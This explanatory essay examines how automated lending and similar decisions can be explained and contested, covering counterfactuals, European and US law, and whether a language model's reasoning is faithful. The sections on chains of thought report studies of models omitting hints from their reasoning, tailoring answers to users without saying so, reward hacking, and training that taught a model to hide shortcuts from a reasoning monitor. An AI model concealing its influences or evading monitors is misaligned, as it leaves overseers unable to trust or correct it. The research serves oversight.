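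A counterfactual that reveals discrimination can also be hard to find. A system might still reject a woman who isn't white if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check each forbidden feature alone and in every combination, which means 31 checks for five features with two values each. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out any that reveal discrimination.

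### Wrong data

An applicant's strongest evidence is usually a mistake in her file. Records may contain the same debt twice, an old job, or a court judgment against someone with the same name. If the applicant proves that the missed payment isn't hers, the lender can correct the record and run its model again. Her risk falls from 40% to 10%, and the lender should approve her.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue for overturning such a refusal on the assumption that the model is right. A lender could dispute that assumption, but it would then be questioning the model it uses to assess everyone else.

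A counterfactual reveals a data error only by luck. Huang and Grote imagine a woman named Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her she would have qualified with a ratio below some figure, and she knows hers is already lower, she will realise something is wrong. But the bank might instead tell her she would have qualified with a larger deposit, which would not expose the error. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be simpler and more reliable. The same step would have helped people facing Robodebt claims.

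### Facts the model left out

The data may be correct but incomplete. The applicant did miss a payment, but she was in hospital that month. The lender's model has no feature for this, so its 40% estimate may be accurate for people with her recorded features but too high for her. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact that would reverse the decision "overruling evidence". In their example, a school accuses a student of cheating, and she produces earlier drafts and a version history to show that she wrote the essay herself.

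Huang and Grote describe a medical case in which a model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain too little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, your risk would not be high" helps him by showing which pattern the model applied to him. He still needs to know enough about diet, anaemia and his own condition to see why the pattern doesn't fit.

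New facts are harder to use than corrected ones, because the lender can't put the hospital stay into its model to see how the predicted risk changes. The applicant has to persuade a person that her risk is lower than 20%, and the two may end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues think decision-makers should be most willing to listen when the model performs poorly or the case is uncertain.

They also offer a mathematical reason to listen. They state that if a lender's predictions are as good as its information allows, more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This is true if the lender refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 50%, but it can be false for a stricter limit such as 20%. Suppose a lender with a 20% limit approves 200 applicants who each seem to have a 15% risk, and 30 of them default. If the lender had known another fact that divided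 them into 100 people with a 5% risk and 100 with a 25% risk, it would have refused the second group. It would then have made five bad loans and turned away 75 people who would have repaid, which is 80 mistakes instead of 30.

The lender would still be better off. A 20% limit makes sense if a bad loan costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good borrower. On that assumption, considering new facts would reduce the cost of its mistakes from the equivalent of 120 lost good borrowers to 95. The lender therefore has its own reason to consider them, but applicants as a group may not benefit.

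### Models that disagree

Developers can often train many different models that are about equally accurate (the Rashomon effect described earlier). These models may disagree about an applicant, and Freiesleben and colleagues think she should be able to use this disagreement to challenge the decision.

If the lender trains ten such models, three might approve the applicant while seven refuse her. Only one decision can be right, given her features and the lender's limit.

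- If the lender should approve her, the seven models that refuse her are wrong, so a model picked at random has a 70% chance of being wrong about her.
- If the lender should refuse her, the three models that approve her are wrong, so the chance is 30%.

She doesn't know which is true, but the chance of error is at least 30% either way. In general, the lower bound is the smaller of the two shares:

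chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This 30% is the chance, before anyone knows the decision, that a model picked at random would decide her case wrongly. It isn't the chance that the lender's refusal is wrong. If the lender should refuse her, every model that refuses her is right, including the one the lender used.

The bound also assumes that her recorded features are correct. It further assumes that the lender in effect picked its model at random from those its training process could have produced under different arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, and that the lender has no good reason to think this model is better than the others.

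Ten models also give only a rough estimate. If 30% of all the models the process could produce would approve her, about 92% of samples of ten would contain one to five approvals. On average, small samples make the bound too low.

Agreement among models doesn't show that a decision is right. If all ten models refused her, the bound would be zero, but they could all have learned the same mistake from the same records. Models trained on the pneumonia records would probably all have rated asthmatics as low risk.

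Freiesleben and colleagues treat this disagreement as evidence that can justify reversing a decision. It seems to be weaker evidence than a data error. The applicant can fairly say that her refusal depended on an arbitrary choice, but the lender can answer that most of its models would have refused her. A three-to-seven split among the models is a good reason for a person to review the case, and perhaps to give more weight to the hospital stay, but it doesn't show that she should get the loan.

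### Asking the model more questions

Affected people need more than a single explanation to find most of this evidence. Huang and Grote, as well as Freiesleben and colleagues, recommend letting them test changes they choose themselves. For example, the applicant could remove the missed payment and see that the lender would have approved her. This also makes it harder for a lender to disclose only the explanations that suit it.

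Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions because someone with enough answers might be able to copy the model or work out private information about other people. People would then need to choose their questions well, but they may not know which facts about themselves matter. Behm knew about his bipolar disorder but might not have connected it with a personality test.

Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers who know the law, the subject and the model, and who could help people decide what to ask. Case workers would cost money, and counterfactual explanations appealed to many people partly because they were cheap. But without such help, the people best able to challenge decisions will probably be those who already have legal or statistical knowledge.

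### European law

Three European laws give people some right to an explanation:

| Law | When it applies | What people can get |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, its significance and its expected consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a review of the decision |
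| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions that use the output of certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly serious effects | A clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The GDPR's Article 22 also gives people a right to contest solely automated decisions. Lenders might have avoided these duties by having an employee approve whatever an outside scoring agency recommended, so that the decision was not "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

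National courts disagreed about how much detail people should get. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes how an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that a company had to disclose only the general weights in its model, not how they had affected one person. This would be almost useless to the refused loan applicant, who might learn that payment history matters a lot on average, but not that it had decided her case.

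The Court of Justice set a higher standard in February 2025. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

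Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The Consumer Credit Directive's new rules have applied since 20 November 2026. They cover any credit assessment that involves automated processing, while the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on it. People can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the result.

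The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers other important decisions, such as hiring. But it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive replaces it for credit scoring. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review.

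Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three of their stronger kinds of evidence. Their argument is strongest for wrong data, since companies must correct inaccurate records and, after the 2025 ruling, explain which data they used. The right to express a view supports using facts the model left out. Their argument is weaker for a right to know how other models would have decided. They infer it from the right to meaningful information and from a passage in the GDPR's preamble about minimising errors, but the lender would have to train extra models to provide this information.

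### American law

In the United States, the credit regulation mentioned earlier requires lenders to give accurate reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 saying that this duty still applies when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew them in 2025, but the regulation remained in force. A list of principal reasons could help an applicant notice a missed payment that isn't hers, but it wouldn't necessarily tell her whether correcting that error would change the decision.

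American courts have also been more willing to accept secrecy. Górski cites Loomis v. Wisconsin (2016), in which the court let the makers of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, keep its workings secret because the decision had a separate rationale.

### Whether current methods meet these duties

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten explanation methods on properties they thought the AI Act requires. They took Article 86 to require a short explanation that includes the features that affected the output and no others, and that changes little when the case changes slightly. SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1. Applying their formula to their ratings gives 0.67 for DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, and 0.40 for LIME.

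The researchers based these scores on their own judgement of the literature, and they warn that a high score does not prove that a method complies with the law. They also gave SHAP full marks for including only features that influenced the output, which seems generous because some versions of SHAP can credit a feature the model never uses. In 2025 the Court of Justice suggested telling the applicant how far different data would have changed the result. A SHAP explanation alone would not show this, as with the two lenders whose Shapley values were identical.

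Sovrano and colleagues' criteria mostly describe how well an explanation represents the model. An explanation could meet all of them, and a loan applicant could still be unable to tell whether the lender's record of her was correct.

Górski thinks better technical explanations would not solve the problem. He calls them a "regulatory fiction", since companies can formally comply while giving people numbers they can't use. In earlier research he cites, lawyers who saw the output of such methods were unsure what to make of it. He would instead require a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument from these to the decision. He argues that we expect a judge to give reasons others can examine, without asking which neurons fired while she was thinking.

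A justification may not reflect how the model made the decision. If the lender cites the applicant's debt but the model relied on her postcode, she might spend months proving that she can afford her debt, and the lender could accept this and still refuse her. Judges' written reasons may not reflect how they decided either, but a higher court can overturn a ruling if the reasons are bad. Górski's proposal would protect people only if a lender that lost the argument also had to change its decision.

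The applicant needs both a faithful explanation and a justification. The explanation would show her that the missed payment raised her risk from 10% to 40%, so she would know what to dispute. The justification would give her the lender's reason for counting missed payments. If the lender counts them because people who miss payments often can't manage their money, she can answer that she missed hers because she was in hospital.

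## Can a language model's own account of its decision be relied on?

A lender can now give the applicant's whole file to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write one word after another. The model can write "refuse" and then a page of fluent reasons.

MYCIN's trace recorded the rules it had applied, and SHAP measures how a model responds to altered cases. A language model instead writes its reasons the same way it writes its answer, by choosing likely words to follow the text so far. The reasons may well match whatever made "refuse" more likely than "approve", but this process doesn't guarantee it, so someone has to test whether they do.

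### Reasons written before and after the answer

If the loan officer asks for reasons after the model has answered, those reasons can't have influenced the answer. They are an after-the-fact explanation, written by the model itself rather than produced by a separate method. The model continues from a text that already contains the file and the word "refuse", so it tends to write reasons that fit both.

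Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to produce long chains of thought because they improve answers to hard questions. This reasoning can affect the answer because the model continues from everything it has already written. If the model calculates that a debt of 12,800 is 40% of the applicant's income, it can use the 40% later.

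But the model can also get from the file to the answer without using what it wrote in between. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful only if the information that matters passes through it, and sets three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer.
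- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Reasoning that discusses only the applicant's debt is incomplete if her postcode also counted against her. The reasoning was not necessary to the decision if the model would have refused her regardless of what it wrote about debt.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness checks for completeness:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
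2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B".
3. If the model switches to B, they conclude that the hint was a driver.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits this approach to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that such hints regularly changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and others at the AI company Anthropic tried it on two reasoning models. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

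Young repeated the test on 12 publicly available models, using 498 exam questions. Written hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and bigger models were not reliably better.

These figures don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, and Young thinks this is partly because the new hints were more explicit and the judge's standard was looser.

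The result also depends on who or what grades the reasoning. Young's other method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose B in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes the answer is B | 53.9% | 97.3% |
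| A data label gives B as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives B | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor's opinion. The phrase search counted any mention of it, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model might mention the professor and then argue for B on other grounds. Likewise, a language model could copy the applicant's postcode into its summary of her file, then discuss only her debt. Someone skimming its account might think the model had disclosed the postcode's influence.

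The test uses exam questions, and a hint about a stolen answer key is much more conspicuous than a postcode in a loan file. It also finds only the omissions that researchers think to look for, and it can't detect the opposite fault, which is citing a reason that didn't affect the decision.

A lender can check for that fault by deleting the missed payment from the file and running the model again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the lender should run each version many times. If the model refuses the applicant 45 times out of 50 with the missed payment and 44 times without it, the missed payment had little effect on the decision, even if the refusal letter emphasizes it.

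### The reasoning and the letter

The applicant will probably see only the final answer, which can leave out even more than the reasoning does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models had given the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
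| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, never used these words in any of its 819 answers, although they appeared in 93% of its reasoning.

A word search can miss a paraphrase, and some of the listed words, such as "consistent" and "evaluation", could appear for unrelated reasons. The prompt also told the models to select exactly one answer, so some omissions may just reflect short answers. But a lender that keeps only the letter will lose much of the evidence about how the model reached its decision. If an applicant appeals, the reviewer should have the reasoning as well as the letter.

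### Influences that arrive in documents

A language model working in an office would get most of its information from emails, bank statements and notes that it retrieves with software tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether getting information this way affects what a model discloses in its reasoning.

Fifteen models received questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. This evidence came either in the user's message or from a tool. It could be a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

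Gema and colleagues then looked at answers that matched the user's views and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than checking for a mention. For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also did so less often when the model had to infer the user's views.

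The share of all answers that follow the user's views silently is

share that follow the views × (1 − share of those in which the reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the user's views, and the decision to do so appears in the reasoning for 30% of those, then 35% of all answers follow the user's views with no record of that decision in the reasoning.

Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. It changed the gap between messages and tools by at most seven percentage points.

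These results are a bad sign for lending, where nearly all the information about an applicant comes from documents and much of it is indirect. A bank statement may list donations to a mosque, for example, without stating the applicant's religion. If those donations affected the decision, the model's reasoning would be less likely to disclose it than if the prompt had said "the applicant is Muslim". This is an extrapolation, since the experiment was about pleasing a user rather than judging an applicant, but a lender could test it by editing the bank statements.

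### Which steps made a difference

Even complete reasoning may not show which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this for small language models solving maths problems. They cut the reasoning off at a given step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is

share reaching that answer with the step − share reaching it without the step

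In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and later that the error might be in the position of point A. Both remarks look like routine checks, but only the second changed the chance of reaching the final answer, raising it from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps by reading the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what the measurements allowed. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. An officer who reads three paragraphs about the applicant's debt and one sentence about her missed payment shouldn't assume that the debt mattered more.

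Important steps were also fairly rare. When the smallest model used its long-reasoning mode, 61% of its responses were already likely to end in the right answer at the first step and stayed that way throughout. Du and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it started writing. This seems too strong, because all 50 continuations included more reasoning. We can predict before someone good at long division starts a problem that they will almost certainly get it right, but they still need to do the working.

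### Looking inside the network

Researchers can get more direct evidence from activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes and generates text. For example, they can train a small model, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the activations at each point in the reasoning. If the probe can predict the answer after two sentences of reasoning, the next twenty may have contributed little to the answer.

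Boppana and colleagues (2026) used probes in this way. As Young describes their results, the activations indicated that models often settled on an answer early and then kept writing as if they were still working it out. Young also cites Ye and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning has less and less influence on the answer after about 70 to 85% of its length.

Suppose the lender's model writes that it will weigh the applicant's income, debt and payment history in turn, but a probe can predict "refuse" before the model has discussed any of them. The lender would then have good reason to doubt that the model decided that way.

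But the lender couldn't learn from the probe why the model refused her. A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, and it can pick up information that is present in the activations but has no effect on the answer. To find out whether the network used her postcode, for example, researchers would have to alter the activations that encode it and see whether the decision changed. Even a successful probe covers only one aspect of a decision, whereas a MYCIN trace shows the steps that led to it.

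### Reading the reasoning as a check

A model's reasoning can be useful for finding problems even if it is often incomplete. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger language model, o3-mini, while it worked on programming tasks. The aim was to catch "reward hacking", in which a model earns a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

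Suppose a lender checks 1,000 refusals by reading the model's reasoning for each, and the applicant's postcode was decisive in 100 of them. If the reasoning mentions the postcode as a reason in 70 of those 100, the lender finds 70 bad refusals. Of the remaining 930, 30 are bad, or about 3%, compared with 10% at the start. If the reasoning mentions the postcode in only 25 of the 100, nearly 8% of the remaining refusals are bad. The check is worthwhile in both cases, but in the second, reasoning that doesn't mention the postcode is very weak evidence that the postcode didn't matter.

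The check should work best on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps. Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A complicated fraud investigation might be such a task. Refusing someone with high debt and a missed payment probably isn't, so a model could easily describe a different process from the one it used to reach that decision.

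Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers monitor models' chains of thought alongside other safety methods. They accept that this monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and warn that it may be fragile, because developers' choices could make the reasoning less informative.

### How training can hide the evidence

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes an example of this fragility, a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so its figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

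*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the finding that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who tracked only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer used to calculate the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

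A lender could easily make the same mistake. If it sees that a model's reasoning mentions postcodes and trains the model to stop mentioning them, the model may still use them. It would be safer to remove postcodes from the files, then test whether the model can still infer them from other information.

Reasoning may also become less informative without such a penalty. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs, which were how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Better basic training and some changes in network design made models better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI calls both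 measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

Network design has already caused a public argument. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes fears that the model does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. A network with recurrent depth runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes the next word. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

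### Letting a readable model decide

A lender could avoid relying on the language model's account by using the model only to extract facts from documents. A readable model, such as a decision tree, would then make the decision from those facts. Leonelli (2026) proposes a design of this kind in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*. He argues that Rudin's advice to use readable models isn't enough on its own, since a decision tree can't process a file full of letters.

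Leonelli's readable part is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect related facts and each fact has a probability that depends on the facts pointing to it. Experts or legal authorities would approve the diagram in advance. His example is a hypothetical benefit claim:

1. The language model reads the documents and reports that the claimant is unemployed, is a resident and has made 18 months of contributions. It also finds weak signs of a regular income.
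2. The network flags a conflict, because unemployed people seldom have a regular income.
3. The language model rereads the evidence about income, such as bank statements, and now finds no income.
4. The network calculates an 87% probability that the claimant is eligible.

A claimant who disagrees can dispute a specific item, such as the contribution record. The trace also gives probabilities for the four conditions: 91% for unemployment, 97% for residence, 88% for contributions and 83% for having no income. If the law requires all four, the overall figure of 87% must be wrong, because the chance that all four are true can't be higher than 83%, the chance of the least likely one. Leonelli's numbers are only illustrative, but the error supports his idea, because anyone who reads the trace can find it.

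He also recommends that the network treat the language model's findings as evidence and not as established facts. Suppose a fifth of applicants with high debt and a missed payment missed it because they were in hospital. These people default 10% of the time and the others 47.5%, which averages out at the 40% in the lender's table. Now the language model reads the applicant's letter and reports a hospital stay. In earlier checks, it reported one for 80% of applicants who really had been in hospital and 5% of those who hadn't. The report is therefore 16 times as likely if she was in hospital:

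odds that she was in hospital = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.80 / 0.05) = 4 to 1

That is an 80% chance, so her risk of default is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 47.5% = 17.5%. This is below the lender's 20% limit, so she gets the loan. She and the loan officer can both follow every step after the reading of the letter.

Leonelli has not tested the design and regards the step from language to facts as an unsolved problem. A language model may systematically miss the wording that matters, and the network will then reach wrong conclusions even if its structure is correct. This step can also introduce bias. If the model recognises a hospital stay more reliably in letters written in polished English, applicants who write less well will get fewer loans, and nothing in the network will show why.

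An auditor would have to compare the extracted facts with the original letters for different groups of applicants. The applicant only needs to see the list of facts in her own case before the lender decides. She can tell that the model put her hospital stay in the wrong month without knowing how it processed her letter.

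## Can a tested track record take the place of understanding?

A lender could check its language model's lists of facts against the applicants' original letters. This would show how often the model makes mistakes, but not how it produces the lists. Some philosophers think such evidence is enough to justify using an AI system, even for high-stakes decisions, without anyone understanding how it works.

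### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for decades, and researchers are still unsure why it helps. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

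In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that AI systems in medicine don't have to be explainable. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises his argument that accuracy should come first where we know little about underlying causes, because less accurate systems harm patients. If a black box finds 900 of every 1,000 cancers and a readable model finds 850, a hospital that chooses the readable model will miss 50 more.

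Rudin argues that readable models are sometimes just as accurate, so the choice between accuracy and readability is often less stark. The comparison with medicines also sets a high standard, because the best evidence for a drug comes from trials that compare patients who take it with patients who don't. The pneumonia researchers suggested a similar trial for their models but had tested them only on past records.

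### Reliable processes

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends a more general version of the argument, which Durán calls computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. Buijsman quotes earlier work in which Durán and Jongsma apply the idea to a system that recommends chemotherapy doses. A doctor can be justified in trusting the dose because the system is reliable, without knowing how the system arrived at it.

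Durán doesn't think a track record is enough by itself. He also wants to know whether the developers used sound methods, whether the system fits with established science, and whether other experts have tested and debated the results. He compares this to how we trust a microscope, partly because of the laws of optics and partly because trained people can judge whether an observation is sound.

Durán's main example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people using more than 1,850 ID photos. It had an AUC of 0.954, which is close to perfect. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained it, it did no better than chance, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original data. Durán still considers the network unreliable because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and he sees no scientific basis for inferring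 criminality from a face.

This seems right, but it requires some understanding of the system. Durán can reject the network only because he knows it judges people by their faces. If a police force had bought it as a sealed box that took in a name and returned a verdict, its test result would have looked excellent. Computational reliabilism doesn't require anyone to follow the network's calculations, but someone has to know what information it uses and whether that information is relevant.

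### Running the model at will

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, claims that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, but that being able to run a model on any case is both necessary and sufficient. To judge whether a model deserves trust for a task, we have to predict how it will behave, which we can learn by running it. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines on this basis without knowing how they work. Reading a complicated program is a poor way to find out what it does. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned of possible bugs in his code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

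Shen allows an exception for simple models. Anyone could judge the lender's points formula on paper, without running it. Running a model also isn't enough to test it in practice, because the tester needs the right answers to compare with its outputs, and running it on invented applications doesn't show who would repay.

Shen accepts that testing requires a clearly defined goal and plenty of data, and that interpretability can help when these are missing. It is especially useful for finding faults. In one case, researchers found that an image classifier was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. They could predict from this alone that it would do badly on pictures of sauce without a spoon.

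### The same standard for people

Another common argument, which Buijsman also finds in London, is that people apply a double standard when they demand explanations from AI systems. A loan officer's stated reasons may not match how he reached his decision, yet banks let him refuse applications. Peters (2024) makes the related point in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientists can never be certain of conclusions they draw from limited observations, whether or not they used AI.

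This is a good answer to anyone who insists on perfect explanations. Buijsman replies that imperfect human reasons are still useful because other people can examine them. If an officer writes that he refused someone over a missed payment, his manager can ask what happened that month. A model biased against seasonal workers also harms more people than an officer with an unfounded dislike of them, because it affects every seasonal worker who applies and he affects only those whose files he handles.

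The double-standard argument also applies to people. Shen notes that we can run a model repeatedly on identical inputs, which we can't do with a person. The lender can give the model the same file with and without the missed payment and compare the results, whereas an officer would probably remember the first file. Although officers are harder to test, a bank that asks for thousands of test results from its model should probably also find out how often its officers are wrong.

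### Three thousand decisions

Suppose the lender picks 3,000 of its system's decisions at random and has reviewers check them against the original documents. The reviewers look for serious errors, such as a refusal based on someone else's debts, and find none. If the system makes such an error in a fraction p of cases, and the errors are independent of each other, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^3000

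If the error rate p is 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 cases is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the lender can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. When no errors are found, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately this limit. If the reviewers had found one serious error, the limit would have been about 0.16%.

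The confidence figure means that a system with a true error rate of 0.1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The chance that this system's error rate is below 0.1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the lender had reason to believe before the test.

The lender can also spoil the result by testing many versions. Suppose it develops 20 versions, each with an error rate of 0.1%, and tests each on a fresh sample of 3,000 cases. The chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the lender reports only a version that passed, that version's record will look much better than it should.

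Even a limit of 0.1% may be too high, because it would allow up to 1,000 serious errors in a million decisions. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the reviewers would have to check about 300,000 decisions without finding an error.

### Cases the test leaves out

The calculation applies only to cases from the same population as the test. Shen describes early medical models that did well at one hospital, which led people to conclude wrongly that they would do well at another. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. The lender would face the same problem if it expanded to another country, or if a recession changed who applied for loans. A new version of the model would also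 need a new test.

The 3,000 decisions may contain less information than they seem to. Suppose they come from 30 branches, and the system makes errors whenever a branch scans its documents badly. The decisions from one branch will then tend to be right or wrong together, so the lender has in effect tested only 30 branches. If none of the 30 has the fault, up to about 10% of all branches could still have it.

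The same arithmetic applies to small groups. If 1% of applicants are seasonal workers, the test will include about 30 of them. Even if all 30 decisions are right, the error rate for seasonal workers could be more than 9%. Those errors would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, so that rate could be accurate and still hide the problem. To test seasonal workers as thoroughly as applicants in general, the lender would need 3,000 of them. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, warn that good average results can also hide such failures when people and AI systems work together. Shen adds that groups who get worse service may leave, so future training data include even fewer of them.

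A track record can omit outcomes. When a lender refuses a loan, reviewers can check whether it used the right documents, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender could learn how often such applicants repay by approving a random sample of those it would normally refuse. If it correctly estimates their risk of default at 40%, about 40 of every 100 of these loans will default, so it may not want to pay for this evidence.

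A test also measures performance only on the goals someone chose to include. A model can process every document correctly and still discriminate. Buijsman describes Krishnan's argument that people can detect discrimination without interpreting the model, by comparing results across groups. This works if they know which groups and results to compare. Shen concedes that someone who sees how a model works may recognise that it is unfair before they can say which definition of fairness it violates.

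Understanding can help with all these gaps because it gives people a reason to expect trouble in cases they haven't tested. But a plausible reason can mislead people badly, as the mastectomy theory did, so the lender should use what it knows about the model to decide what to test next.

### Whether people can use a track record

Buijsman's main objection is that an accurate system may not lead to accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final choice. He cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a system's stated accuracy only slightly influenced lay people. Those told it was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. Seeing how often the system was right had a somewhat larger effect. Agreement settled at 85 to 90% when the system had been right every time, and at around 75% when it had been right 55% of the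 time.

A very good record can also make people careless. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less time and effort than those with a 75% accurate one, and did worse. Buijsman also describes a study by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers kept relying on it just as much after it became less accurate. Explanations seemed to reduce this risk.

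Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that favouring interpretability in medicine is a "lethal prejudice". They point out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build one. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time alone, a black box is right 90% of the time, and a readable model 87%. If doctors follow the black box in half of their cases and the readable model in nine out of ten, they will be right about 85% of the time with the black box and 86% with the readable model. (This assumes that the cases in which they follow the advice are no easier or harder than the rest.)

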